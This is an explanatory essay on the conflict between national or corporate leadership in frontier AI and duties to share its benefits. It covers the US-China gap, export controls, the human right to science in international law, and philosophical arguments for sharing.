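# Leadership in AI and the Duty to Share Its Benefits

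## What is the conflict between leading in AI and sharing its benefits?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and, by extension, the companies and states that build them. A general-purpose system can write software, answer a medical question and draft a contract, while older AI programs did a single job. A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, build these systems. These companies and their governments want to be ahead of everyone else, and regularly promise that everyone else will benefit.

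AI leadership means being ahead in building frontier AI, getting people to use it, or setting the rules for it. A country can lead in one of these without leading in the others. For example, Chinese companies trail in building frontier AI, but they give away most of their best models, which people use around the world, including in the United States. Benefit sharing means deliberate efforts to give people outside the leading countries or companies access to AI's economic and social gains. This is close to the definition used at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research institute. The institute's paper *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) also collects AI leaders' promises to share benefits. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, lists "broadly distributed benefits" first among the principles in its charter. China's government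 made "shared benefits" one of the three principles of its 2023 initiative on governing AI.

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025) define benefit-sharing more narrowly in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, requiring that the distribution be fair and happen under safe conditions. A state that subsidises its AI exports to win allies shares benefits in the wide sense but perhaps not in the narrow one. The wide sense is more useful for comparing proposals, because most real offers are made from mixed motives.

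### Who leads, and what a lead depends on

At the start of December 2026, the strongest publicly available model was Claude Fable 5.2, from the American company Anthropic. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far open-weight models trail the leading closed ones. Anyone can download, run and adapt an open-weight model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. For each open-weight model, Raschka took its score on a common index and looked up when a leading closed model had first reached that score. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

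Other measures put China further behind. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the gap at six and a half months, based on dozens of tests. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* estimates nine months, assuming American firms and officials succeed in closing off both chips and techniques. The estimates differ partly because they use different tests, and none can account for models that laboratories have built but not released. Still, all of them are in months, whereas the gap was once as wide as five years, according to the German broadcaster DW. The two countries' industries are also structured differently. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading American companies against a changing group of dozens of Chinese ones.

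A frontier model requires compute (the specialised chips and data centres that train and run AI systems), data, training methods, and skilled people. Money buys compute and attracts skilled people. The American advantage lies mostly in compute. 80,000 Hours estimates that the US has roughly 16 times as much as China. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites a UN scientific panel's count of the 500 largest AI supercomputers as 75% American and 15% Chinese, which implies a ratio nearer five. China is not short of talent, since more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree there and a growing number stay to work.

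### Why anyone wants a lead

National security is the reason governments give most often. A model that is good at finding software weaknesses helps attackers as well as defenders, and 80,000 Hours describes Anthropic's Claude Mythos as the first to raise serious security concerns of this kind. A state that is ahead has some months to prepare before a rival gains the same capability. The White House named its AI plan "Winning the Race", and David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, argued that every month mattered because the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China".

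Leading in AI also brings economic benefits. The first company to deploy a new system can win customers before competitors arrive, and a government whose companies supply the world's AI gains tax revenue, jobs and some influence over the companies' customers. It is less clear how much of this depends on having the best model. China's six leading AI companies are a few months behind and together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn, but they also give their best models away, so the lag cannot explain the whole difference.

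The remaining reason to lead concerns everyone, at least as its proponents see it. If some AI systems will be powerful enough to shift the balance between states, it matters who builds them first, and many people in the American debate would rather it not be an authoritarian government. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to keep the lead of democracies over autocracies "as large as possible", so that democracies have room to slow down and make their systems safe. For people in other countries, this is the most serious argument for leadership because it offers them a safer first encounter with the technology. To accept it, however, they have to trust the leader's account of its own intentions.

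In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough and got no clear answer. Without a clear answer, a government can always put off sharing until its lead is a little larger.

### What there is to share

The word "benefits" covers at least five things:

- **Knowledge:** the scientific discoveries that people make with AI, and the methods for building AI itself.
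- **Access:** the use of finished systems, through an app, a paid service or a downloaded model.
- **Resources:** chips, data centres, datasets and technical training, with which others could build or adapt systems of their own.
- **Money:** a part of company profits, or of the tax revenue that AI brings in.
- **A say:** influence over how companies design the systems and what rules apply to them.

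Dennis and colleagues focus on sharing resources, access and money. In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, the philosophers Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) defend a claim to "material benefit", which they distinguish from a mere opportunity to benefit and from a right to take part in governing the technology. They think the right to take part probably exists too, but needs its own argument. The UN scientific panel gives more weight to influence over the technology. It attributes the divide between countries to differences in their capacity to influence how AI develops, and treats access as only part of the divide.

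A country can have one of the five and lack the rest. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who diagnose cassava plants by pointing a phone at a leaf. The model is small enough to run on the phone, so it works without a signal. Their country has access to a useful system that nobody abroad can switch off, but this does not give it a data centre, a share of any AI company's profits or a say in what the next generation of models will do. In interviews for *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026), one person who works on such projects wanted open access "combined with the local capacity to actually use it", and another named ownership as the main benefit.

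### Solidarity, and what it is not

A leader might share because it expects something back, because the law requires it, out of pity, or out of solidarity. Politicians use the word "solidarity" loosely, and Barbara Prainsack and Alena Buyx tried to define it for the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body. In Prainsack and Buyx (2011), *Solidarity*, it consists of shared practices that reflect a collective commitment to carry costs, financial or otherwise, in order to assist others. Under this definition, a passenger on a delayed plane who realises that the person in the next seat will also miss a connection feels only sympathy until they act, for example by lending that person a phone to rearrange the journey. The two passengers need only be alike in the one respect that matters at the time, and Prainsack and Buyx (2017), *What is Solidarity?*, made recognising that likeness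 part of the definition.

Solidarity in this sense can start between two people, become a group habit, and finally be written into contracts and laws, as in a welfare state. Some other writers think help stops being solidarity once the recipient has a legal right to it. Prainsack and Buyx's version suits AI better, since an informal habit of generosity between states would be unreliable.

Three neighbouring ideas are easy to confuse with it:

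- **Charity** runs downward, from the better-off to the worse-off, and the recipient has no claim to it. Solidarity assumes that giver and receiver stand level in the relevant respect, however unequal they are in others.
- **Exchange** gives in order to get something of equal value. Solidarity often brings a return but does not depend on one. If the United States supplied cheap AI to a country on condition that it backed American policy towards China, that would be exchange.
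- **Justice** concerns what people are owed, whether or not anybody feels connected to them. Researchers at the University of Vienna put the difference in the relation between the parties, which solidarity emphasises and a rule for fair distribution can ignore.

Philosophers distinguish solidarity among the members of a group from solidarity with others. The first kind usually needs roughly symmetrical attitudes, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Solidarity in Social and Political Philosophy*. An American engineer and a Kenyan farmer do not obviously form a group. But Prainsack and Buyx allow that a shared threat can supply the likeness between people, and some of the dangers of AI, such as cyberattacks and help with biological weapons, cross borders easily. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, who mention solidarity only as a further argument that they do not develop, appeal to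 a vaguer idea of a common human enterprise in which nobody should be left behind against their will. The shared threat seems a stronger basis for worldwide solidarity, if people come to see it as shared.

### Who would owe what to whom

AI's benefits are easier to share within a country than across borders. A government can tax an AI company and spend the money on its own citizens, who can vote it out if it doesn't. Foreigners have no vote, and Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of AI Benefit Sharing* accordingly treats the international problem as less likely to solve itself. Yet the home country is not the only one with a claim to the gains. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025), a paper on the point at which automation could fund a universal basic income, lists contributors in many countries: workers, users, the people whose data and writing the systems learn from, and suppliers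 of energy and raw materials.

States and companies also differ in what they can do. A state can tax, legislate and sign treaties, and the drafters of human rights law assigned duties mainly with states in mind. A company can cut its prices, publish its models or pledge its profits, but it answers to its investors and must obey its home state's export controls, which require a licence to send goods, software or technology to foreigners. A company that wants to share may therefore be unable to. In June 2026, for example, a US export order forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks.

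### Where the conflict lies

A lead is relative, so a leader in AI can lose ground by slowing down or by helping a rival speed up, and some kinds of sharing do one or the other. Sharing a cure for malaria leaves a country's own patients no worse off, but a company that shares its method for training a frontier model keeps the model and loses its lead once a rival has followed the method. Leading therefore conflicts with sharing model weights, chips and training methods, but hardly at all with subsidising use or giving money.

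ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese models trail American ones by six to seven months, and would trail by 13 to 14 if Chinese developers could not read published American research, copy techniques that American companies have already shown to work, and train on the outputs of American models. By this estimate, American companies already give away about half of their potential lead, mostly without meaning to.

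The main proposals for sharing AI, which include structured access and windfall clauses, can be grouped the same way. Structured access lets people use a model through a service that the model's owner controls, with limits on who uses it and for what. A windfall clause is a company's promise to give away a set share of any extraordinarily large profits from AI.

| What the leader shares | Typical proposal | Effect on the lead | What the recipient still lacks |
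|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Open-weight release | Shrinks it at once, since rivals can run and study the same model | Compute to run it widely |
| Compute | Chip exports, shared data centres | Shrinks it if a rival obtains or rents the capacity | Methods and skilled staff |
| Training methods | Publication, technical exchange | Shrinks it for any rival with enough chips | Compute |
| Use of a system | Structured access at low prices | Small, unless a rival trains on the outputs | Control, since the owner can end the service |
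| Discoveries made with AI | Open publication | Small | The systems that made them |
| Money | Windfall clause, global fund | Small | Any part in development |
| A say | Seats in international bodies | None on capability, but may limit how the leader uses it | Everything else, unless the say is strong enough to win it |

Two of these rows, use and compute, are less clear-cut than they look. Use becomes a transfer of technology when a rival practises distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, so American companies now guard even their ordinary paid services. Compute can reach users the leader did not intend. Data centres elsewhere in Asia have rented capacity to Chinese firms. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, reports that the Chinese developer Zhipu delayed its releases after Washington tightened the rules. A data centre in a poor country does not by itself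 threaten anyone's lead, but Washington worries about who else might use it.

The forms of sharing that least threaten a country's lead in AI mostly leave the recipient dependent. Clare, Manning and Dennis note in their summary of *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* that money is the most flexible benefit to receive but may do nothing for a country that wants to take part in developing AI. Shared compute could help such a country, but it could also slow progress at the frontier by drawing chips away from it. Cheap access to AI can even extend a lead by giving the leader's companies more of the world market. Leaders can therefore help a government that mainly wants better clinics and crop advice without giving up much of their advantage, but a government that wants to build its own frontier systems needs the inputs they compete over.

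## Does international law oblige states or companies to share the benefits of AI?

Human rights law includes a right to share in scientific progress and its benefits, known as the right to science. States proclaimed it in article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948 and wrote it into a treaty, the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, in 1966. More than 170 states have ratified the Covenant and so have a legal duty that extends to AI, but lawyers disagree about how much these states owe to people in other countries. The United States has not ratified the Covenant. Companies cannot join treaties and have weaker responsibilities.

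### From a declaration to a treaty

The drafters of the Universal Declaration had recently seen Nazi Germany conscript scientists and use their work for genocide. Yu (2025), in *The Complex Interplay Between Intellectual Property and the Right to Science*, recounts that the Soviet delegate, Alexei Pavlov, called the benefits of science "the heritage of mankind" and proposed that article 27 require science to serve progress, democracy and peace. Other drafters rejected the proposal because they feared that governments would use those goals as a pretext for controlling research.

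The other dispute concerned people who are not scientists. The drafters had deleted "benefits", which left only a right to share in scientific advancement. Guy Pérez Cisneros of Cuba objected that not everyone was gifted enough to contribute to science, and proposed adding "and its benefits". René Cassin of France agreed, and the drafters adopted the Cuban wording unanimously.

In the Covenant, the phrase became a right "to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and its applications". Yu thinks the change made little difference, since the drafters passed it with hardly any dissent. Besson, in *International cooperation under the human right to science*, thinks it did lasting damage by turning a right to take part in science into a right to receive its products, which lawyers then forgot because the rights to health and food served the same purpose better. The French, Spanish and Russian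 versions of the Universal Declaration support her reading of the original phrase, since they all refer to participating in science where the English refers to sharing in it.

A government could satisfy a right to enjoy the benefits of AI by giving everyone cheap access to a system built abroad. A right to participate would also cover doing AI research and having some influence over its direction.

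### What the right covers

For decades there was little official guidance on the right. The main text is now *General comment No. 25* (2020), by the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a group of independent experts who monitor how states carry out the Covenant. A general comment is the Committee's interpretation of part of the Covenant. It does not bind states as the treaty does, but lawyers treat it as authoritative.

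The Committee sided with participation. It also defined "benefits" broadly, to include the material results of research (vaccines, fertilisers, instruments), scientific knowledge itself, and the contribution of science to forming citizens who can think critically. Under this definition, a medical AI system is a material result and a published training method is knowledge. The Committee also asks that what people receive be of good quality, meaning the most advanced science that is generally accepted and verifiable. A lawyer could argue from this that poor countries should not have to make do with outdated models, though an opponent could reply that a secret model is not verifiable science.

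Under the Covenant's principle of progressive realization, a state may take time to achieve the full right, but it must take steps towards it using the maximum of its available resources. The Committee limits this leeway. The first steps must come immediately or reasonably soon, the state must act against discrimination from the start, and there is a strong presumption against moving backwards. The Committee's examples of moving backwards include "legal and policy changes that reduce the extent of international collaboration on science".

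The Committee also lists twelve core obligations, which states must treat as priorities. A state that does not meet them has to show that it made every reasonable effort. Four of them matter most for AI:

- ensuring access to those applications of science that are critical to health and other economic and social rights;
- giving priority in public research spending to the greatest needs, such as health and food;
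- removing laws and practices that unjustifiably limit access to scientific knowledge and its applications;
- fostering international scientific cooperation, without restricting the movement of people, goods and knowledge more than the Covenant permits.

The word "critical" narrows the claim to access considerably. There would be a good case for access to a system that reads chest X-rays in a clinic without a radiologist, but not to one that writes advertisements. General-purpose models are harder to classify because the same model can do both.

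### What states owe beyond their borders

The Committee finds a "reinforced duty" of international cooperation in article 2 of the Covenant, articles 55 and 56 of the UN Charter, and article 15(4) of the Covenant, in which states recognise the benefits of scientific cooperation. It gives four reasons: some science needs a worldwide effort, countries are very unequal in science and technology, poorer countries should share in the results, and the most serious dangers cross borders. It names autonomous weapons that use AI as one of these dangers.

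The Committee wants rich states to pay for scientific education and research in developing countries and to regulate access to the results so that people there can afford them. It also asks them to counter the "brain drain" of scientists rather than encourage it. A state that wants to lead in AI will find this last request hard to accept, since its laboratories recruit talent from all over the world. The Committee is more accommodating about sharing benefits, which it wants states to do "with due incentives and regulations". This leaves room for a company to profit from what it invents.

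The Committee published the comment in April 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT, and its five paragraphs on new technologies are mostly about managing risk. The Committee expected AI to bring large gains in productivity, but also unemployment and discrimination. It asked states to expand the benefits while reducing the risks, to make companies check their systems for harm to human rights, and to regulate who owns and controls data. It also warned that separate national rules would perpetuate the technological divide between countries. It did not discuss who should have access to chips or the strongest models, which governments now argue about.

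### Patents and trade secrets

Article 15 of the Covenant also protects the "moral and material interests" of authors in their scientific work. A company might want to invoke this as a human right to intellectual property, against other people's right to benefit. The Committee says the authors' right differs from most legal entitlements in intellectual property systems, and Besson calls it a mistake to derive a human right to intellectual property from it. Yu thinks some but not all parts of intellectual property have a basis in human rights, so a conflict between a patent and the right to science may sometimes be a conflict between two human rights.

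The Committee says that patents encourage research but also do harm. They draw money towards profitable subjects and away from the diseases of the poor, some patent rules restrict the sharing of information, and owners can set prices that many people cannot pay. States therefore have a duty to stop unreasonable costs for essential medicines, seeds and schoolbooks from undermining people's rights. For example, a government can issue a compulsory licence, which allows another manufacturer to make a patented product without the owner's consent. All of this applies equally to a patented drug that a company discovered using AI.

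Yu warns that the general comment can also be used to argue for stronger patents. The Committee asks states to protect scientific knowledge as well as spread it, so a company can argue that without strong patents there would be little to spread. He also doubts that human rights arguments achieve much by themselves, and thinks they could not have persuaded the rich countries that opposed a waiver of patent rules on Covid-19 products.

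Secrecy is probably a bigger obstacle to sharing frontier AI than patents are. Patents are public, and a compulsory licence lets others use what they describe. But the owner of a leading model usually keeps its parameters and training methods secret, and a patent licence does not reveal them. The nearest precedent that Yu mentions is a set of non-binding UN guidelines from 2008, which say that pharmaceutical companies should by default disclose information that bears on access to medicines. No government has a well-tried legal tool for making a company hand over a model.

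### Solidarity in UN documents

Cecilia Bailliet reported to the UN General Assembly on AI as the UN's Independent Expert on human rights and international solidarity. Her report, *Artificial intelligence and international solidarity* (2024), describes international solidarity as a principle of international law and finds that the world lacks "an equitable sharing of AI solidarity benefits and risks". She points out that the global South supplies minerals and energy for AI while most of the ethical principles for it come from the North.

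Her recommendations mainly aim to protect people from AI systems. Governments and companies that use AI to make decisions should involve the people affected, assess the effects on human rights before they collect or process data, and submit to independent audits. If somebody complains of discrimination, the institution should have to show how it used the technology. She comes closest to benefit sharing when she asks companies to fund public data on the environment and to give grants so that people from the South can take part in consultations. She also asks the UN to create a fund for language models in all languages. She does not recommend transferring chips or sharing profits.

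The companies that contributed to the report had an even narrower idea of solidarity. Bailliet lists fourteen practices they described, such as training on diverse data, testing for bias and removing disinformation, none of which involves giving away technology or money. Some governments wanted more. At the meeting where Bailliet presented her report, South Africa's delegate called for technology transfer to the global South in a discussion of AI in education, according to the United Nations' summary, *Promise of Artificial Intelligence Must Not Blind Us to Risks*.

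Bailliet relies on the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, a European directive on companies' duties, and a draft UN declaration on the right to international solidarity. Only the directive is binding law. UNESCO's member states adopted the AI recommendation, which calls for more solidarity so that people have fair access to AI, but it does not bind them as a treaty would. The United States was not a member of UNESCO at the time.

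UNESCO's older Universal Declaration on Bioethics and Human Rights (2005), which is also not binding, is more explicit about sharing. In article 15, states agreed that the benefits of scientific research "should be shared" within the international community, particularly with developing countries. Article 13 encourages solidarity among human beings. But the declaration covers only medicine, the life sciences and related technologies as applied to human beings, so it could cover a drug that AI discovered but hardly a coding assistant.

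| Text | What it contains on sharing | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| UN Charter, articles 55 and 56 (1945) | A general pledge to cooperate on economic and social problems | All UN members |
| Universal Declaration, article 27 (1948) | A right to share in scientific advancement and its benefits | Nobody directly, though many commentators regard the Declaration as customary law |
| Covenant, article 15 (1966) | A right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress | States that have ratified, including China but not the United States |
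| UNESCO bioethics declaration, articles 13 and 15 (2005) | Solidarity, and sharing the benefits of research with developing countries | Nobody |
| General Comment No. 25 (2020) | A detailed reading of article 15 | Nobody by itself, but it carries weight in interpreting the Covenant |
| UNESCO recommendation on AI (2021) | Solidarity for the sake of fair access to AI | Nobody |
| Draft declaration on international solidarity | A right to international solidarity | Nobody (still a draft when Bailliet cited it in 2024) |

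### The United States and China

The United States signed the Covenant in 1977 but has never ratified it. It must therefore not defeat the treaty's purpose, but it does not have to carry the treaty out, and the Committee does not review its conduct. The UN Charter does bind the United States, but Besson observes that the Charter's duties to cooperate hold only between states and have no settled content.

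Customary law could in principle fill the gap, because it binds even states that have not ratified a treaty. Yu reports that many commentators now consider the Universal Declaration to be customary law. But a custom forms when states follow a rule because they believe the law requires it, and article 27 has had less attention than almost any other part of the Declaration, so it would be a weak basis for a claim against the United States.

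China ratified the Covenant in 2001. It must therefore take steps towards the right to science to "the maximum of its available resources", report on them to the Committee, and justify any restrictions. That is a demanding standard for a country with one of the world's two largest AI industries. It applies most clearly to people in China, though. A farmer in Gansu has a much firmer claim on the Chinese government than a farmer in Kenya, who has to rely on the duty of international cooperation.

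Export controls show most clearly how far the Covenant would restrain a leader in AI. The Netherlands and Japan have ratified it, and both restrict exports of chipmaking machines. Under the Committee's reading of article 4, a restriction must have a basis in law, promote "the general welfare in a democratic society", leave the core obligations intact, and be the least restrictive measure that would work. Article 4 does not mention national security, although the Covenant's article on trade unions does. A government would argue that protection from attack is part of the general welfare, and would probably win that argument.

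It would then have to show that a narrower measure, such as checking who the final user is, would not be enough. A ban on selling advanced machines to chipmakers in a rival state might well meet this test. A ban on all AI services to a poor country, including medical ones, would be much harder to defend. No international court appears to have applied the right to science to export controls, so the governments concerned decide for themselves whether their controls comply with it.

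Enforcement is weak even against states that have ratified. They report periodically to the Committee, which publishes criticisms but cannot impose penalties. The Committee has complained that science is one of the subjects states give least attention in these reports. A separate protocol, in force since 2013, lets individuals bring complaints to the Committee, but neither China nor the United States has joined it. The Committee also insists that people must be able to enforce the right in national courts, but whether they can depends on each country's law.

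### Why companies have only responsibilities

The Covenant's duties fall on states, and Besson distinguishes these duties from responsibilities. A state owes duties to the people under its control, who can claim them as a right. Others, including companies, private researchers and states with no control over those people, have responsibilities to help fulfil the right. No particular person can claim these, so someone who gets nothing from AI has no claim against OpenAI under the right to science.

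The Committee tries to reach companies through governments. It says that states should require large technology companies to look for and prevent harm to human rights, and that states have an obligation to regulate the multinational companies they control, even when those companies operate abroad. China has ratified the Covenant, but the United States, where most frontier AI companies are based, has not.

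The UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, apply to companies everywhere but are not legally binding. Under them, companies should check whether they are harming people's rights, stop if they are, and offer a remedy. The European directive that Bailliet cites makes some of these duties binding on large companies and requires them to have a complaints procedure, although the EU has since postponed the directive's start. Her example of a complaint against an AI company is based on data protection law. The Norwegian Consumer Council filed it against Meta, which planned to train AI on its users' content unless they opted out.

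These rules concern harm, so a company that discriminates against nobody, respects privacy and keeps all its earnings can comply with all of them. To derive a duty to share from them, one would have to argue that withholding a benefit is itself a harm. That argument is most plausible for goods such as essential medicines, which people can die without, and much less plausible for most of what AI companies sell.

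### How much the right can carry

Few specialists are satisfied with the Committee's account of what states owe one another. Achermann and Besson (2023), in *International cooperation under the human right to science*, welcome its finding that states have a duty to cooperate but criticise nearly everything it says about that duty. The Committee mostly says what states "should" do, which leaves it unclear whether the specific measures are binding. It does not specify what a state has to do to share benefits. It separates "developed" from "developing" states without saying which of them owes what, and it says little about international organisations and private bodies.

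The doubts predate the general comment. In 1987 the lawyers Philip Alston and Gerard Quinn examined how states had negotiated the Covenant and concluded that its references to cooperation did not oblige any particular state to give any particular kind of help. A government that wants to pursue AI leadership can still rely on this conclusion. It can also quote the Committee, which allows states "a wide margin of discretion" in choosing how to realise the right. On the sceptics' view, almost any national AI strategy that includes a modest aid programme would comply.

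Besson agrees that the duty is still "largely indeterminate" but thinks lawyers can make it more definite by starting from the nature of science. Both science and the threats to it involve people in many countries, so no state acting alone can protect its own people's right to science. Each state therefore owes it to its own people to cooperate. Most treaties that mention scientific cooperation, such as those on climate and biodiversity, treat science as a means to some other end and create obligations only between states.

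Besson's version of the duty is firmer than the Committee's, but less useful to a country that wants a transfer of resources. All states owe it equally to one another, and it does not grow with a state's wealth or technical capacity, as duties of development aid do. It would better support a Kenyan researcher's claim to work with foreign laboratories on equal terms than a claim to a percentage of their income. Besson also warns that cooperation can spread a single way of doing science at the expense of others. If so, an AI leader that supplied its own models to the whole world could still fall short of what the right requires.

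Yu finds that, for generative AI, the right gives people both a claim to the benefits, which favours developing the technology, and a claim to protection from its dangers, which favours restraining it. He is wary of treating human rights as trump cards in policy disputes, partly because the other side usually has rights to cite as well. A leader in AI can say that it restricts access to a model to protect the public from cyberattacks, and the Committee accepts limits on science for safety. The leader would still have to show that the restriction is proportionate, which is perhaps the most useful thing the right adds to the argument.

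Courts have begun to take the right to science more seriously. Besson notes that in May 2025 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights endorsed the reinforced duty of scientific cooperation in an advisory opinion on the climate emergency. Interpretations that deal with AI still come mainly from scholars and UN experts. Achermann and Besson want states to build international institutions that would decide which state or organisation owes what. No institution has that power over AI, so each government decides for itself how much cooperation it owes. In 2009 a UNESCO expert meeting in Venice named building scientific institutions as a duty of states, but the Committee left it out of its list.

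## Is there a moral duty to share, and does it outweigh loyalty to one's own country or shareholders?

International law mostly leaves governments to decide how much they owe people abroad, and it requires little of companies beyond avoiding harm. Some philosophers think both have a moral duty to do more. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh made an unusually full case for this in July 2026, giving five arguments that the benefits of advanced technology belong to everyone. Gabriel works at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, which would be among those with a duty to share.

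The paper opens with two inventions. In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed forceps for difficult births. They kept the instrument secret for more than three generations, hiding it under surgical drapes. Other doctors had to wait until 1723, when the Flemish surgeon Jan Palfijn published his own similar device. By contrast, after Volvo's engineer Nils Bohlin invented the three-point seat belt in 1959, the company let other carmakers use the patent for free. The belt has since saved an estimated 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the United States alone.

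Gabriel and Kasirzadeh limit their claim to technologies that could transform many areas of life and do enormous good if well distributed, and they expect AI to qualify. People can benefit directly by using a system, or indirectly through public services or a share of the financial returns. The claim gives a reason to share that other reasons can outweigh, so a defender of national loyalty can accept it but has to show that loyalty weighs more.

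### Need, and the cost of helping

The human rights argument starts from basic needs such as food, health, shelter and education. If people cannot meet one of these needs without a particular technology, they have a claim to that technology. In urgent cases, such as when people need a drug during an epidemic, the claim overrides the owner's right to exclusive control. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh use a short list of rights that leaves out disputed ones, such as paid holiday, so that people who doubt the longer lists can still agree.

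They concede that AI is not yet necessary in this sense for most of its uses, so they add a looser condition, that a technology need only be the best feasible way to secure a right. Mobile phones, for example, improved incomes, schooling and public health in poor countries without the conditions that often come with foreign aid or the decades that institutional reform can take. Most of the argument for sharing AI rests on this looser condition, so it depends on whether AI is in fact the best feasible way to secure a given right. In a village without clean water, a pump will do more for people's rights than a chatbot, so the human rights argument would favour the pump.

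Philosophers disagree about whom these claims bind. On one view, a person's own state owes the help, and if it fails, the duty passes to richer states or to anyone else with the means, including AI companies. On the other view, companies and individuals have the duty from the start but may choose how to carry it out, as long as they do their fair share and perhaps some of the share of those who do nothing. On both views, the claim ends once people's basic rights are secure. But securing those rights can require more as societies get richer, because the standard for a decent education or decent health care rises. If AI tutors become a normal part of schooling, children without them may have a claim to them.

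The argument from beneficence covers every kind of benefit, including those unrelated to basic needs. Its strict version requires everyone always to do whatever produces the most good overall, which most people find too demanding. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh prefer a milder principle, that if we can achieve something extraordinarily good with little sacrifice, we ought to do it. This applies to anyone in that position, as AI developers often are.

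The obvious objection is that frontier AI is very expensive to build. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that the relevant cost is relative to the gain, which could be vast. But measuring cost this way removes much of the milder principle's appeal. Almost everyone agrees that we should save a stranger's life if it takes an afternoon, but far fewer agree that we should give up half our income because the money would do a hundred times as much good elsewhere, although that cost is also small relative to the gain. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that the philosopher Richard Miller counts absolute costs, and they leave the matter open.

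The cost of building a model is best considered separately from the cost of sharing it. Once a company has trained a model, it has spent the training money whether or not it shares the model. Giving a clinic free use then costs the company only some computing and perhaps a lost sale. The case from beneficence is strong for this kind of sharing but much weaker for handing over training methods, which could lose the company its lead.

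### Luck, shared knowledge and the world economy

A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times more likely to die before the age of five than one born in a high-income country. According to the argument from circumstances of birth, this is unfair because the child did nothing to cause it, and the fortunate should help correct it. Some philosophers place this duty on states, others on individuals and companies too. The duty lasts as long as birthplace shapes people's prospects, well after everyone has enough to eat.

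Gabriel and Kasirzadeh give two reasons for the fortunate to share technology rather than send money. Past technologies such as steam and electricity did much to decide which countries became rich, and the transfers of money that could equalise people's chances are not happening. These reasons support using whatever means are available and give technology no special status. On this argument, an AI company could offer cash of equal value instead.

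A deeper objection is that an unfair situation may not oblige anyone to fix it. The political philosopher David Miller, in *A Response to Miller on Nationality and Global Equality*, also rejects the starting point. He thinks critics of national loyalty who call nationality "morally arbitrary" assume what they need to prove, since the dispute is about whether nationality matters morally. His objection applies when the phrase is used to deny that compatriots have special duties to one another. Norwegians can owe one another something special even though it is arbitrary that a particular baby is Norwegian. But these duties do not show that a baby born elsewhere has no claim on Norwegians at all.

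The tree of knowledge argument rests on the fact that AI systems build on centuries of mathematics and science and on a vast amount of public writing. By the ordinary norms of science, anyone who draws on this work should add to it. At a minimum, a developer should publish, but Gabriel and Kasirzadeh allow secrecy where a discovery could do serious harm, and want the developer to contribute in another way in that case, such as by providing useful tools. They also think money should go back into the education and health of people who might become scientists.

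The philosopher Robert Nozick denied that we must pay for benefits we never asked for, so nobody owes a neighbour money for pleasant music that drifts over the fence. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that AI companies, unlike the passive listener, collect public knowledge on an industrial scale and sell what they make from it. This is a good reply against AI companies, but it would be weak against someone like a baker who uses chemistry. It also does not settle how much a company owes, because using an idea leaves just as much of it for everyone else.

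A related version of the argument is based on the work of people who contribute now, such as miners who dig up the minerals for chips, teachers, transport workers, and taxpayers who fund research. Companies already pay for much of this through wages, taxes and prices, but Gabriel and Kasirzadeh doubt that they pay everyone fairly. They also consider what a fisherman on a remote island contributed, and answer that nobody can trace contributions in such detail, so the practical course is to make sure that everyone benefits. This is a reasonable way to administer the principle, but it implies that the principle itself may not cover everyone. Applied strictly, the principle would give more to a programmer whose published code was used to train the models than to the fisherman. Both versions of the argument bind mainly those who profit from the shared stock, namely developers and their investors.

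Finally, the argument from global economic justice would hold even if a company had built its AI from nothing. Many philosophers think a country's economic institutions must be fair to everyone because people depend on one another through them, people cannot easily opt out, and the rules deeply affect their lives. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh say the same of the world economy, whose results fall short of even modest standards of justice, with 650 million people hungry and 150 million children stunted. They blame, among other things, trade rules that protect rich countries' industries and laws that let multinational companies escape liability for what they do abroad.

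The duty to make the world economy fairer falls first on wealthy countries and on those who gain most from global supply chains. AI companies depend on these chains and have unusual power to help. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think more of the duty passes to the companies if others do not act. The duty lasts until the world economy is just, which could take a very long time. An AI company could object that it did not write the trade rules, but it would still be profiting from them. The stronger objection, made by defenders of national priority, is that the world economy is too unlike a state for this kind of justice to apply at all.

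### Solidarity and common ownership

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh list exposure to risk as a ground for sharing, separate from solidarity. If a developer's model helps criminals attack a hospital in Nairobi, the patients bear a risk they did not choose, for the sake of profits that go to others. This is an argument that the developer owes them compensation, whether or not it feels any solidarity with them. The duty grows with the danger and shrinks if the developer makes its systems safer.

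Solidarity, as Prainsack and Buyx define it, starts from the fact that the hospital in Nairobi and one in Chicago face the same attackers. People in Chicago who recognise this have a reason to carry some of the cost of protecting both. Defensive tools and warnings about dangerous models would be the natural things to share first. Sharing them should also matter to a government that cares only about its own citizens, since attackers cross borders.

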